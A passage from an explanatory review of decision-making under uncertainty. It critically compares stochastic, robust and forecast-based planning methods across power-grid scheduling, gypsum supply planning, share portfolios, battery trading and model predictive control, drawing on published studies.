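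Schulze and McKinnon also object that the calculations were too imprecise. Problems with many on/off decisions are hard to solve exactly, so the software usually stops once it has proved that its plan is within some percentage of the best possible cost. Tuohy and colleagues set this tolerance at 1%, which is more than the saving they were trying to measure. On any single day, one method might have looked cheaper only because its calculation stopped closer to the optimum. They checked one week with a tolerance of 0.1%, and the total cost changed by only 0.02%. This suggests the actual errors were much smaller than 1%, though one week is a small part of the year.

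Schulze and McKinnon used a solver tolerance of 0.1%, about the same as their saving from planning within the day. The solver alone could explain that saving only if the single-forecast calculations nearly always stopped at the edge of the tolerance and the stochastic ones at the exact optimum. The opposite is more likely, because stochastic problems are harder to solve.

Many other studies report larger savings. *Review on Stochastic Methods Applied to Power System Operations with Renewable Energy*, by Zhou, Botterud and Liu, lists eleven reported savings from stochastic unit commitment, ranging from 0.39% to 5.4%. It also notes that the field has no standard framework for comparing methods, so these figures may reflect differences between the tests as much as between the power systems.

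### A rival without a reserve

A method's apparent saving can vary greatly depending on which alternative it is compared with. Arrigo, Ordoudis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Power Flow Under Uncertainty*, compared several methods for deciding a day ahead how much each generator should produce in a single hour. Their test network had 12 generators and four wind farms, which supplied about 30% of demand on average. They planned with up to 6,000 samples of wind output and tested every plan on another 4,000.

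One method was chance-constrained planning, which limits the probability of breaking an operating constraint, here to 5%. The table shows the main results on the 4,000 test samples.

| Plan | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost | Average load shed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, no reserve | €16,810 | €9,398 | 9.32 MW | 0.4 s |
| Stochastic, 100 scenarios | €15,367 | €4,971 | 1.43 MW | 1.6 s |
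| Stochastic, minimising the average cost of the worst 5% of 100 scenarios | €16,277 | €3,456 | 0.02 MW | 9.2 s |
| Robust, set around all 6,000 samples | €16,514 | €3,486 | none | 2.6 s |
| Robust, set around 30 selected scenarios | €16,293 | €3,453 | 0.02 MW | 1.9 s |
| Chance-constrained, using sampled scenarios | €15,364 | €4,853 | 1.26 MW | 119.7 s |
| Chance-constrained, using a box around the samples | €16,545 | €3,493 | none | 1.3 s |

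The ordinary stochastic plan cost 8.6% less than the single-forecast plan, a saving almost 30 times as large as the 0.3% in the British study. The difference is probably mainly because the single-forecast plan had no reserve. It shed an average of 9.32 MW, which a modest reserve would have reduced. The result shows the danger of treating a forecast as certain, but not how much an operator with a reserve would gain by switching to stochastic planning.

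The robust plan that covered all 6,000 samples cost 7.5% more on average than the stochastic plan, but its costs varied less and it shed no load. When the uncertainty set was built around only 30 scenarios, the robust plan's extra cost fell to 6.0%. Its results were then almost identical to those of a stochastic plan that minimised the average cost of the worst 5% of scenarios, so the difference between the robust plan and the ordinary stochastic plan mainly reflects how much risk the planner accepts.

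The two chance-constrained plans gave very different results although both were designed to keep the same 5% limit. The first minimised the average cost across 3,582 randomly chosen samples, treated as equally likely scenarios. It was in effect a stochastic program with more scenarios, so it cost about the same as the stochastic plan but took 75 times as long to compute. The second was built for the worst point in a box drawn around the samples, which made it slightly more expensive than any of the robust plans.

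A single-forecast plan can also schedule too much reserve. Argonne National Laboratory's *Systematic Evaluation of Stochastic Methods in Power System Scheduling and Dispatch* (2016) compared methods on a standard test system with 20% wind. The single-forecast plans tended to cost more than the stochastic ones because they scheduled more reserve, though they needed much less computing. The report notes that a suitable lower bound for the wind forecast is important for balancing cost and reliability. The cost difference between the two kinds of plan therefore depends partly on that bound.

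### How wide should the robust set be?

Pandžić, Dvorkin and colleagues compared stochastic, robust and interval planning on the same test system in *Toward Cost-Efficient and Reliable Unit Commitment Under Uncertainty* (2015). An interval plan minimises cost under the central forecast but must also cope with any wind output within a given range. The standard version must be ready for wind output to swing between the bottom and top of that range within an hour. Pandžić and colleagues proposed an improved version that prepares only for changes no larger than those in their wind scenarios.

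The system had 19 wind farms, which supplied between 10% and 50% of the energy. Pandžić and colleagues started with 1,000 wind scenarios for each farm. The stochastic planner used ten of these, while the other planners used the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. They then tested each plan on about 2,000 separately generated wind outcomes, based on historical forecast errors.

| Plan | Average extra cost compared with the stochastic plan | Largest extra cost | Average reduction in computing time | Load shedding |
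|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | – | – | – | some at almost all wind levels |
| Improved interval | 2.0% | 4.8% | 53% | in some cases, but less than stochastic |
| Robust | 3.5% | 8.3% | 93% | none |
| Interval | 11.8% | 39% | 41% | none |

The stochastic plan cost the least in every case, even with a penalty of $10,000 for each megawatt-hour of load shedding. An operator who considers any load shedding unacceptable might prefer to pay 3.5% more for the robust plan. The robust plan was also much faster to compute, which matters for large networks.

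The robust plan in the table had to withstand any combination of outputs within the 19 ranges, including every wind farm being at the bottom of its range at once. Pandžić and colleagues also tried smaller budgets of uncertainty, which limit how many farms can differ from their forecasts. Budgets of more than eight farms made the plan more conservative and more expensive. Even with the budget that gave the lowest cost, the robust plan usually cost more than the improved interval plan, but in two cases it cost less. In one of those two cases, it also shed more load and did so more often.

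The budget that gives the lowest cost therefore isn't always the best one, and Pandžić and colleagues found no systematic way to choose the budget before solving the problem. They picked the cheapest by comparing results on the test outcomes, much as Schulze and McKinnon picked the best reserve with hindsight.

The differences at low wind levels are less certain. When wind supplied 10% of the energy, the robust plan cost at most 0.8% more than the stochastic plan, and the improved interval plan cost less than 0.5% more. The solver's tolerance was 1%, which could account for differences this small but not for the interval plan's 39% extra cost in the worst case. The comparison also left out the usual plan with one forecast and a reserve, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods would improve on ordinary practice.

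### Who chooses the test outcomes?

A stochastic plan by definition has the lowest average cost over its own scenarios, apart from solver error, so testing it on those scenarios cannot show whether they are realistic. Schulze and McKinnon would have missed the harm from their uncorrected wind scenarios if they had tested their plans on those same scenarios. They used historical wind for the test because, as they note, nobody can be certain that any simulator represents reality.

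Some tests favour robust plans instead. *Adaptive Robust Optimisation for Frequency-Constrained Market Clearing Problem* (2026) takes a plan that ignores uncertainty and tests it in the worst cases the robust model identified. At all but the lowest level of uncertainty, this plan costs 37 to 76% more than the robust one. The robust planner prepared for exactly these cases, so the result shows how much protection the robust plan can give, but not whether that protection is worth paying for on ordinary days.

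A fairer comparison reports both average and worst-case costs, as *A Robust Optimization Framework for Flexible Industrial Energy Scheduling* (2025) does for a cement plant's energy schedule. At one setting of the model, robust planning reduced the worst-case cost by only about 2%, from €1,248.0 to €1,221.6. At another, it raised the expected cost by 55%, from €171.6 to €266.8. Because the figures come from different settings, they don't show how much the 2% reduction would add to the plant's expected cost.

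In long-term planning, differences in data can be mistaken for differences between methods. In *Data-Driven Stochastic Distribution System Hardening Based on Bayesian Online Learning*, Shi, Li and Wang (2025) studied how to protect a power network in Redfield, Iowa, from extreme weather by strengthening poles, burying lines and replacing transformers. They tested each plan in 50 trials of 50 random outages and measured how much customer demand for electricity went unmet.

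| Plan | Average unserved electricity |
|---|---|
| Robust | 96.31 kWh |
| Distributionally robust | between the robust and stochastic plans |
| Stochastic | 57.11 kWh |
| Shi and colleagues' method | 24.05 kWh |

The robust planner minimised the loss in the most severe outage, so its higher average is unsurprising. Shi and colleagues report each plan's average and the range of averages across trials, but not the loss in the most severe outage, where the robust plan should do best.

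The paper's own method is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation. The main difference is that it learned from 24 years of local outage records, while the other two methods that used probabilities took them from mathematical models. Its lower average is therefore probably due more to better data than to a better decision rule. If the test outages resembled those records, the test also favoured this method.

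The utility also had no outage records for improvements it hadn't yet made, so Shi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how each improvement would change the outages, using assumed reductions in the chance of failure. A real test would have to wait until the utility had made the improvements and been through several years of storms.

### What do grid operators use?

Operators have been slow to adopt stochastic planning. Zhou and colleagues, whose review covers work up to 2015, found that the industry made only limited use of probabilistic methods, although they list projects at the American grid operators MISO, ISO New England and ERCOT. In *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment*, Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth (2025) still thought operators were unlikely to adopt stochastic methods soon. One obstacle is computing time. Another, according to Arrigo and colleagues,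 is that operators find it difficult to produce a small but representative set of scenarios.

Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth therefore tried to improve the single forecast instead. They combined wind forecasts from two weather models, choosing the weight on each to minimise the cost of the resulting schedules. On a 24-node test network, these schedules cost 1.8% less than schedules made by weighting the forecasts by their past accuracy, although the combined forecast was slightly less accurate. The saving over a simple average of the two forecasts was only 0.4%.

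The costs also changed erratically with the weights. The accuracy-based method put 48.3% of the weight on the first forecast, which cost about $1.840 million a day. The cost was $1.820 million at 48.8% and $1.817 million at 45.3%. Small changes in a forecast can change which stations the solver switches on, so part of the 1.8% difference may be luck.

Probabilities are starting to enter ordinary practice, for example at ISO New England. The *2026 Regional Electricity Outlook* (ISO New England, 2026) reports that the company's day-ahead market now schedules energy and reserves together. The company has also developed a prototype that forecasts a range of possible electricity demand for the next seven days (ISO New England, 2026). Its stated purpose is to explain the existing forecast better, not to make it more accurate. Lutenegger, a director at the company, says a possible future use of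 probabilistic forecasts is to adjust reserve requirements to the level of uncertainty. In the example with calm and windy days, a similar change reduced the average cost from 70 to 50 without a stochastic program.

Probabilities can also help an operator decide how reliable the reserve needs to be. Wind farms and groups of flexible electricity users can now sell reserve in the Nordic day-ahead markets, but they may not always be able to deliver it. *Refinement of Reliability Grid Codes in the Provision of Ancillary Services* proposes that the operator set the required reliability by weighing the cost of buying reserve against the expected cost of a shortfall.

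## What do comparisons in supply planning, investment and energy trading show?

An Italian cement producer needs gypsum at 15 factories and books trucks from 24 suppliers each week, before it knows how much each factory will use. It can cancel surplus trucks and get back 70% of their transport cost, but if it books too few, it buys the missing gypsum elsewhere at a higher and less certain price. Maggioni, Potra and Bertocchi, in *A scenario-based framework for supply planning under uncertainty*, compared stochastic programming and robust optimisation on this problem. They had 48 weeks of recorded demand, from March to June of 2011, 2012 and 2013, but no records of prices for these emergency purchases, so they drew the prices at random from within 20% of the average.

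The stochastic planner minimised the average cost over the recorded weeks. There were three robust planners:

- The box planner prepared for any combination of demands and prices within the recorded ranges, including the highest demand at every factory at once.
- The ellipsoid planner used the same box for demand but assumed that emergency prices would not all be extreme together.
- The recourse planner worked out a separate correction for each recorded week, then chose the bookings with the lowest worst-case cost over those weeks.

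The stochastic plan's expected cost was about 107,000 a week, and the box plan's worst-case cost was about 382,000. The first figure is an average and the second a worst case, so their ratio of more than three doesn't show how much more expensive robust planning is. Most of the difference comes from demand, since the worst-case cost is still 344,000 when emergency prices are fixed at their averages.

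### The same weeks for every plan

For a fairer test, Maggioni and colleagues went through the last 24 weeks one at a time. Each planner booked trucks using only data from earlier weeks, then saw the new week's demand and made the cheapest possible correction. They repeated the test on 2,000 simulated sets of demands and prices, and on a single extreme week with very high demand and prices everywhere.

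| Plan | Total cost, 24 real weeks | Total cost, simulated weeks | Cost of the extreme week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 1,931,000 | 3,526,000 | 350,000 |
| Robust, box | 2,608,000 | 4,227,000 | 339,000 |
| Robust, ellipsoid for prices | 2,358,000 | 3,974,000 | 347,000 |
| Robust with recourse | 2,333,000 | 3,916,000 | 353,000 |

With corrections allowed, the robust plans cost 35%, 22% and 21% more than the stochastic plan in the real weeks, and 20%, 13% and 11% more in the simulated ones. The stochastic plan was the cheapest in 23 of the 24 real weeks.

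The box plan costs more than the stochastic plan because of how it divides trucks among the factories. It has no more trucks in total, since the suppliers can only deliver so much. To prepare for high demand everywhere, the box planner books extra trucks for some factories and none for three others. In an ordinary week, those three have to buy all their gypsum at emergency prices while other factories cancel trucks they don't need.

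In return, the box plan saves about 11,000 in the extreme week. It costs an average of 28,000 more in each real week, so it would be cheaper overall only if more than about seven weeks in ten were extreme. The saving is small because the company can always buy gypsum elsewhere. A firm that had to shut a factory when it ran out would lose much more.

The box and ellipsoid plans had almost the same worst-case cost when each was measured over its own set. In the real weeks, the ellipsoid plan cost about 10% less than the box plan.

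Maggioni and colleagues acknowledge that comparing costs is one-sided, since the stochastic planner aims for low average cost. They argue that a robust plan would let the company keep one contract for months instead of negotiating every week. However, they tested every method with new weekly bookings and no cost for negotiation, so the test doesn't measure this benefit. They also did not try a budget of uncertainty, which would have limited how many factories could have high demand at once. The 35% is therefore the extra cost of using a very cautious uncertainty set, and a smaller set might have cost much less.

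They also tried to prepare the corrections in advance. If a new week's demand is a weighted average of earlier weeks' demands, the company can apply the same weights to the corrections it planned for those weeks. This did not work in any of the 24 weeks. With 15 factories and fewer than 50 recorded weeks, a new week's demand is very unlikely to be an exact weighted average of earlier ones.

Robust plans are often quicker to compute. The stochastic plan took 16 seconds with 48 scenarios, and the box plan took about a tenth of a second. But an ellipsoid can require a different kind of solver (Cuvelier, 2015, *Implementing and Comparing Stochastic and Robust Programming*). Maggioni and colleagues' solver could not find an ellipsoid plan with whole numbers of trucks, so they allowed fractions of a truck in the comparison. Cuvelier compares algorithms for facility location (choosing where to build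 sites such as warehouses) by how many problems each solved and how long it took. The results can help someone choose software, but not decide which kind of plan is cheaper.

### Robust share portfolios

Investors can correct a portfolio every month, but they have to estimate average returns from a short and noisy record. The equal-weights study showed that an optimiser that treats these estimates as exact can do worse than one that doesn't use them. Robust portfolio models instead assume that each true average return lies within some distance of its estimate.

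Suppose asset i has an estimated average return mᵢ, the estimate could be wrong by up to δᵢ, and the investor puts a share wᵢ of the portfolio into it. The share is negative if the investor sells the asset short, which is a bet that its price will fall. The worst case is a lower return on everything the investor holds and a higher return on everything sold short, so the worst average return is

Σ mᵢwᵢ − Σ δᵢ|wᵢ|.

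The second term penalizes every position, and penalizes assets more when their returns are harder to estimate. With one year of data on an asset whose monthly return has a standard deviation of 5%, a 95% confidence interval for the average monthly return extends about 2.8 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Few assets have an average return that high. The robust investor therefore gives little weight to the estimates and holds something close to the portfolio with the lowest risk.

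Tests of robust portfolios have given different results depending on the ordinary portfolio used for comparison. *Robust optimization approaches for portfolio selection* (Georgantas, Doumpos and Zopounidis, 2021) describes a 2011 study by Guastaroba and colleagues that used London Stock Exchange data from 1995 to 2005. The study compared a portfolio that minimised conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst cases, with two robust versions. Out of sample, the portfolios performed similarly on all five measures: mean return, median return, standard deviation, standard deviation counting only downward moves, and return relative to downside risk. One likely reason is that the ordinary portfolio was already cautious, since limiting conditional value at risk is itself a form of robust planning.

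Kim, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Robust equity portfolio performance*, compared much more aggressive portfolios. Their investor could buy or sell short 49 American industry portfolios from 1980 to 2014, and chose a new mix every month using the previous 12 or 24 months of daily returns. The ordinary "mean-variance" portfolio had the highest estimated return for a given level of risk. Its target annual volatility was 20%, and the robust portfolios were calculated with the same level of risk aversion. The table shows the results with 12 months of data, before trading costs. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns.

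| Portfolio | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Average loss in worst 5% of months | Amount traded each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance | 27.9% | 0.62 | 21.4% | 643% |
| Robust, box | 13.8% | 0.64 | 8.6% | 47% |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 16.2% | 0.69 | 10.4% | 220% |
| Lowest variance | 10.6% | 0.49 | 7.2% | 111% |
| Equal weights | 12.7% | 0.47 | 10.6% | 3% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that robust portfolios are better at reducing worst-case losses. Their robust portfolios did have much smaller losses than the mean-variance portfolio, but this alone is not evidence that the robust method is better, because they also took much less risk. An investor could have reduced risk more simply by keeping 37.5% of the money in the mean-variance portfolio and the rest in Treasury bills. By a rough calculation, this mixture would have been about as volatile as the box portfolio, with at least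 as high a return and an average loss of about 8% in the worst months.

The mixture with Treasury bills would still have traded far more than the box portfolio, about 240% of its value each month compared with 47%. If every trade cost 0.1% of its value, the full mean-variance portfolio would lose almost 8 percentage points of return a year and the box portfolio about half a point. Their Sharpe ratios would then be roughly 0.40 and 0.60. At a cost of 0.2%, the mean-variance portfolio would no longer have the higher return. A robust investor trades less because small changes in the estimates hardly affect the portfolio.

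All the robust portfolios had higher Sharpe ratios than the equally weighted portfolio, with both 12 and 24 months of data. But the lowest-variance portfolio, which doesn't use estimates of average returns, had slightly smaller worst-case losses than the robust ones, although the difference was not statistically significant. An investor who cared only about bad months could therefore do without those estimates.

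The ranking by return also changed over time. The mean-variance portfolio earned more than the box portfolio in six of the seven five-year periods. The exception was 2000 to 2004, after technology shares collapsed, when the mean-variance portfolio gained 16% and the box portfolio 87%. In 2008 and 2009 together, the mean-variance portfolio lost 43% and the box portfolio 21%, while the market lost 19%.

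### When should a battery trade?

A battery owner can buy electricity in a cheap hour and sell it in an expensive one. In the day-ahead markets of Germany and Spain, the owner has to decide around noon the day before which hours to use. In *From electricity prices to profits*, Weron and Maciejowska (2026) tested whether a full distribution of prices helps with this choice. Their battery holds one megawatt-hour, charges in one hour and discharges in a later hour of the same day. They tested on prices from 2022 to 2024 and always fitted the forecasts to data from the previous year.

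The point-forecast trader picks the pair of hours with the highest forecast profit and stays out of the market if that profit is negative. The distribution-based trader picks the pair with the highest median profit and stays out if the probability of a loss reaches a chosen threshold.

To estimate that probability, the trader needs to know how prices in different hours move together. If both prices turn out 30 higher than forecast, the profit barely changes. Most of the methods tested keep this information by adding the errors from one whole past day at a time to the forecast for all 24 hours. Each past day gives one possible set of prices, and so one possible profit for each pair of hours.

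With no operating costs, trading was profitable almost every day and the distribution gave no clear advantage. The next table shows the results with a cost of €40 per megawatt-hour, roughly the grid fee that energy-intensive companies paid in Germany in 2024. It gives each profit as a percentage of what a trader with perfect foresight would have earned.

| Strategy | Profit, Germany | Days traded, Germany | Profit, Spain | Days traded, Spain |
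|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast, trade every day | 80.4% | 100% | 40.2% | 100% |
| Point forecast, skip forecast losses | 83.0% | 92% | 61.4% | 75% |
| Distribution from the same price model | 83.8% | 82% | 64.1% | 56% |
| Best of seven distribution methods | 85.5% | 81% | 67.0% | 63% |
| Worst of seven distribution methods | 80.1% | 81% | 60.0% | 63% |

Three of the seven distribution-based strategies in Germany, and six in Spain, beat the point-forecast trader who skips days with a forecast loss. The best one earned 3% more than that trader in Germany and 9% more in Spain. It also did better on bad days. In Germany, its profit was above −€13.82 on 95% of trading days, compared with −€21.77 for the point-forecast trader. In Spain, most of the possible improvement came from skipping days with a forecast loss, which needs only a point forecast.

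The best method also had a better central forecast. It averages price models fitted to four different lengths of history, whereas the point-forecast trader uses a single model. The method in the third row of the table allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same price model as the point forecast and adds that model's past errors. Its gain is only 0.7 percentage points in Germany and 2.6 in Spain.

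Even these gains may be overstated, because Weron and Maciejowska report each method at the loss threshold that gave the highest profit, apparently over the same years used for the test. The point-forecast trader had no such adjustment and traded whenever the forecast profit was above zero.

### Why profit is a poor test of a forecast

In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies*, Hirsch and Ziel (2026) examine whether battery profits can show which forecast is better. They note that a trader who only wants the highest average profit does not benefit from a full distribution. Such a trader needs only the mean price in each hour.

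If the mean forecasts were correct, the distribution could not have raised average profits in Weron and Maciejowska's study. The gains must have another source, possibly the optimiser's curse. The trader chooses the best of 276 pairs of hours, so the forecast profit of the chosen pair is probably too high. Refusing to trade when the probability of loss is above 0.3 or 0.4, instead of 0.5, corrects for this. A point-forecast trader could make a similar correction by trading only when the forecast profit is above, say, €10. Weron and Maciejowska did not test this strategy, so their results don't show that a trader needs a distribution to earn the extra profit.

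Hirsch and Ziel also show that very different forecasts can lead to identical trades. For example, suppose the mean prices in four successive hours are 20, 40, 70 and 100, but a forecaster predicts 20, 90, 30 and 100. A battery that charges in one hour and discharges in another buys at 20 and sells at 100 under either forecast, so it earns the full profit of 80 even with the bad one. If the battery instead needs two hours to charge and two to discharge, the correct forecast leads it to buy in the first two hours and sell in the last two, for a profit of 110. With the bad forecast, it buys in the first and third hours and earns only 50. A ranking of forecasts based on a one-hour battery, like the one in Weron and Maciejowska's study, may therefore not hold for a larger battery.

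Some trading rules earn more when the forecaster overstates the uncertainty. In many studies, the trader sets a maximum buying price and a minimum selling price from the quantiles of the forecast. Suppose prices average 50 in the cheap hour and 100 in the expensive one, both normally distributed and independent with a standard deviation of 10. A trader who sets the limits at the 80% quantile for buying and the 20% quantile for selling completes both trades on 64% of days and earns an average of 36 a day. If the forecaster falsely reports a standard deviation of 20, the limits loosen, the trader completes both trades on 91% of days, and the average profit rises to 47. Weron and Maciejowska's traders accept any price in their chosen hours, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

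Hirsch and Ziel compared seven forecasting models on German prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. When a trader maximised expected profit, the models with the best statistical scores also earned the most. If the trader was cautious and instead maximised the average profit in the worst 10% or 25% of cases, the highest profit came from a model that had scored worse than the statistically best model on every measure.

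That model earned more because it understated the risk. Under its forecasts, profits should have fallen below a certain level on 10% of days, but they did so on about 32%. The best-scoring model was also too optimistic, but less so, at 16% to 19%. A cautious trader who underestimates the risk trades more, and in this market extra trades were profitable on average. Someone comparing only total profits would have chosen a model that did badly at limiting losses, which was the trader's aim.

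Weron and Maciejowska also found a mismatch between scores and profits. For German prices, the method with the best score for hourly price distributions earned 81.0% of the perfect-foresight profit, while the method with the worst score, which adds a model's own past errors, earned 83.8%. They attribute the first method's low profits to its assumption that prices in different hours are independent. When they scored forecasts of the battery's profit instead of prices, the ranking was closer to the ranking by money earned but still didn't match it. The method that earned 83.8% came fifth of seven when they averaged the scores over all pairs of hours.

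Choosing a separate threshold for each method hides some errors in the probabilities. If one forecast gives a loss probability of 0.3 whenever another gives 0.4, the two lead to the same trades once each is used with its best threshold. The profits therefore can't show which probability is right, which matters to an owner who wants to set a limit on risk in advance.

Hirsch and Ziel recommend judging forecasts by statistical scores, by how well they predict the result the trader is trying to optimise, and by money earned. They recommend trusting a model more when all three agree. Weron and Maciejowska's best method does fairly well by this standard. It had the best scores for profit forecasts in both countries, and the highest profits once trading costs were included. A researcher could test how much of its advantage comes from the distribution by giving the point-forecast trader the same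 averaged price forecast and a minimum profit for trading, setting both traders' thresholds on earlier data, and rerunning the comparison.

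## Does the choice matter less when plans can be revised?

A seller loses less from a poor order if it can be corrected later. In the stocking problem, suppose customers will wait while the shop reorders missing units at 5 each. Each missing unit then costs an extra 3 instead of a lost margin of 8, while each leftover unit still costs 2. The best first order is therefore 100, the quantile of demand at level 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6.

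The shop now serves every customer, so revenue averages 1,350 a day. Profit is revenue minus 2 for each unit in the first order and 5 for each unit reordered.

| First order | Reason for choosing it | Expected profit, no reorder | Loss compared with best | Expected profit, reorder at 5 | Loss compared with best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | best guaranteed profit | 400 | 350 | 825 | 75 |
| 100 | best order if reordering is possible | 650 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
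| 135 | mean as point forecast | 685 | 65 | 882.5 | 17.5 |
| 200 | best order if reordering is impossible | 750 | 0 | 850 | 50 |

Reordering cuts the loss from planning on the mean from 65 to 17.5, and the loss from planning for the worst case from 350 to 75. It also lowers the value of knowing demand in advance from 330 to 180. But a seller who optimises over the whole distribution and ignores the option to reorder will order 200 and earn less than one who orders the mean.

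The British grid study found a similar pattern, with smaller savings from stochastic planning when operators could revise their schedules within the day.

### Planning again, or planning to learn

Many planners revise their decisions repeatedly. A car's navigation system picks the fastest route under current estimates of travel times, then updates the route as those estimates change. Engineers call this model predictive control. At each step, the planner makes a single forecast of future conditions, finds the best plan as if that forecast were certain, carries out only the plan's first action, and then plans again from the resulting state.

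Stochastic dynamic programming also takes account of what the planner will learn later. Let y be the state that today's decision leaves for tomorrow, such as the stock in the warehouse, and let Z be tomorrow's uncertain outcome. V(y, Z) is the lowest cost from then on, which each planner calculates by applying the same rule to later days. The two planners minimise different totals:

- dynamic programming: today's cost + E[V(y, Z)]
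- model predictive control: today's cost + V(y, E[Z])

For example, suppose a merchant has one item to sell and pays 3 for each day it stays in storage. Today's offer is 10. Each later day brings an offer of 28 with probability 1/4 and 4 otherwise, so the average offer is 10. A merchant who plans on the average sells today, because waiting appears to cost 3 and gain nothing. A merchant who uses dynamic programming waits for an offer of 28. On average, that takes four days and costs 12 in storage, leaving 16.

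The first merchant would react to an offer of 28 if one came, but doesn't count on being able to turn down the low offers. The drawback of dynamic programming is the amount of calculation. With ten reservoirs that can each be at ten levels, there are ten billion states to evaluate.

### How much does replanning on one forecast lose?

Replanning on the mean loses nothing in the quadratic problems with certainty equivalence. Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2024), in *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*, proved that it also loses little under small uncertainty in a much wider class of problems, those with smooth costs and dynamics and no hard limits. In these problems, ignoring the noise changes each action by an amount proportional to the square of the noise's standard deviation. The cost curve is almost flat near the best action,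 so the loss grows with the square of that change, and so with the fourth power of the standard deviation. Halving the noise cuts the loss to about a sixteenth.

The fourth-power rule can fail when a system has limits. Messerer and colleagues simulated an unstable system that a controller had to bring close to zero, with a steep penalty for falling below −0.1. The loss followed the rule when the noise was small. Once the standard deviation reached about 0.1, the rule failed for some starting points because the noise could push the system below the limit. They conclude that methods that model uncertainty can do much better only when disturbances are large or constraints matter.

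A house with a solar panel, a battery and a hot-water tank has several such constraints, since the battery and the tank can each run empty or fill up. Pacaud, Carpentier and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on this problem in *Optimization of a domestic microgrid equipped with solar panel and battery*, with a new decision every 15 minutes. Their version of dynamic programming, designed for larger problems, cost less than model predictive control on average and in most test scenarios, and both beat a fixed set of rules. In an earlier study, *Stochastic optimal control of a domestic microgrid equipped with solar panel and battery* (2018), they put the advantage at a few percent.

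### When the simpler method wins

Dynamic programming needs a distribution, and with few data the estimated distribution may be badly wrong. Suppose the merchant has recorded four offers, one of which was 28, but such offers come only one day in twenty. A merchant who treats the records as the true distribution will, on average, wait 20 days and pay 60 in storage to earn 28, while one who plans on the average of the records sells today for 10.

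Keehan, Philpott and Anderson (2025), in *On the Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Dynamic Programming and Model Predictive Control*, studied a larger version of this problem. A merchant sells down a stock at random prices, in any amounts, and pays storage costs that rise with the square of the remaining stock. Both planners know only N past prices. Apart from a small correction for the merchant's impatience, each sells until the cost of storing one more unit equals the expected gain from waiting. At today's price p, the two planners estimate that gain differently:

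- dynamic programming: the average of max(pᵢ − p, 0) over the recorded prices pᵢ
- model predictive control: max(average recorded price − p, 0)

The first figure is never smaller than the second, so the dynamic programmer always keeps at least as much stock. One abnormally high recorded price can greatly increase it.

Keehan and colleagues simulated 100,000 selling periods for each case, drawing new records every time. All the price distributions had a mean of 1.

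| Price distribution | Number of recorded prices at which model predictive control earned more |
|---|---|
| Triangular, with a tail of low prices | none |
| Triangular, with a tail of high prices | up to 4 |
| Exponential | up to 10 |
| Lognormal, with a heavier tail of high prices | up to 50 |

With two recorded prices from the lognormal distribution, dynamic programming did better than model predictive control for typical records, but worse on average because of the few cases where one recorded price was extremely high. Keehan and colleagues also proved that for exponential prices and any fixed number of records above one, dynamic programming's expected loss grows without limit as the merchant becomes more patient, while model predictive control's result stays bounded.

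They explain the simpler method's success as a hidden form of distributionally robust optimisation. A merchant who can wait benefits when prices vary, so the worst distribution with a given mean is the one with no variation, and planning on the mean amounts to planning for that case. If the mean is correct, the merchant earns on average at least as much as planned.

The opposite is true when the uncertainty affects constraints. A hydroelectric operator who expects average rainfall every month sees no reason to save water for a dry spell. Variation hurts this operator, so a plan based on the mean assumes the best case, and costs are on average at least as high as predicted. This fits the result for the house with a battery, where demand and sunshine were uncertain. Keehan and colleagues present the distinction as guidance rather than a guarantee, because the shape of the distribution also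 matters.

Neither planner in the simulations added new prices to the records while selling. A real merchant who had waited weeks for a price of 28 would start to doubt that it would come, much as a computer scheduler can raise its estimate of a job's length when the job keeps running. Keehan and colleagues agree that updating could help, but point out that the merchant would have to solve the dynamic program again after each update, and that a new freak price would cause the same problem.

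### The price of robustness in control

A controller with little data can also explicitly guard against errors in the distribution. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, measured what the controller loses by doing so in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The mean is enough to choose an action in such problems when the state is known. But here the controller receives only noisy measurements, and choosing how much weight to give each reading requires knowing how large the disturbances are compared with the measurement errors.

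Their robust controller minimises the worst expected cost over all zero-mean distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the sample. They compared it with an ideal controller designed with knowledge of the true distribution. If the family contains the true distribution, the extra cost has an upper limit that grows in proportion to ρ when ρ is small, and with its square when ρ is large. For independent disturbances with a variance of 1, which the sample reproduces correctly, the limit as a fraction of the ideal cost is

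2ρ(2 + ρ).

This is about 4% at a radius of 0.01, 42% at 0.1 and 600% at 1.

A small radius is safe only with a lot of data. A planner with d uncertain quantities needs about 2ᵈ times as many samples to halve a small permitted loss while keeping the guarantee, or roughly 1,000 times as many when d is 10. Each time step adds more uncertain quantities, so the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical.

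Martin and Belgioioso then simulated an unstable system over five steps, with between 50 and 50,000 samples. A little robustness reduced the true cost with 50 or 100 samples, but with larger samples every increase in the radius raised it. This agrees with Lam's result that robust methods lose their advantage in average cost once data are plentiful. The simulated losses stayed below the theoretical limit even though the samples were far too few for the guarantee to apply, which suggests that controllers need less data in practice than the theory requires.

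### Safety margins tuned by simulation

People often handle uncertainty by adding a margin to a simple plan. For example, they look up the journey time and leave ten minutes early. Reservoir managers plan on one rainfall forecast but set upper and lower limits on the water level. Powell argues in *The parametric cost function approximation* that researchers have wrongly dismissed such plans as crude, and that plans with properly tuned margins may easily beat stochastic programming.

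The usual two-stage stochastic program chooses all later actions in each scenario as if the whole future were already known. A merchant planning this way would assume that the item will sell on the best day of each scenario, and would therefore be too willing to wait. A simulator can reveal information one step at a time, as in reality, and can include details that would make a stochastic program too large to solve.

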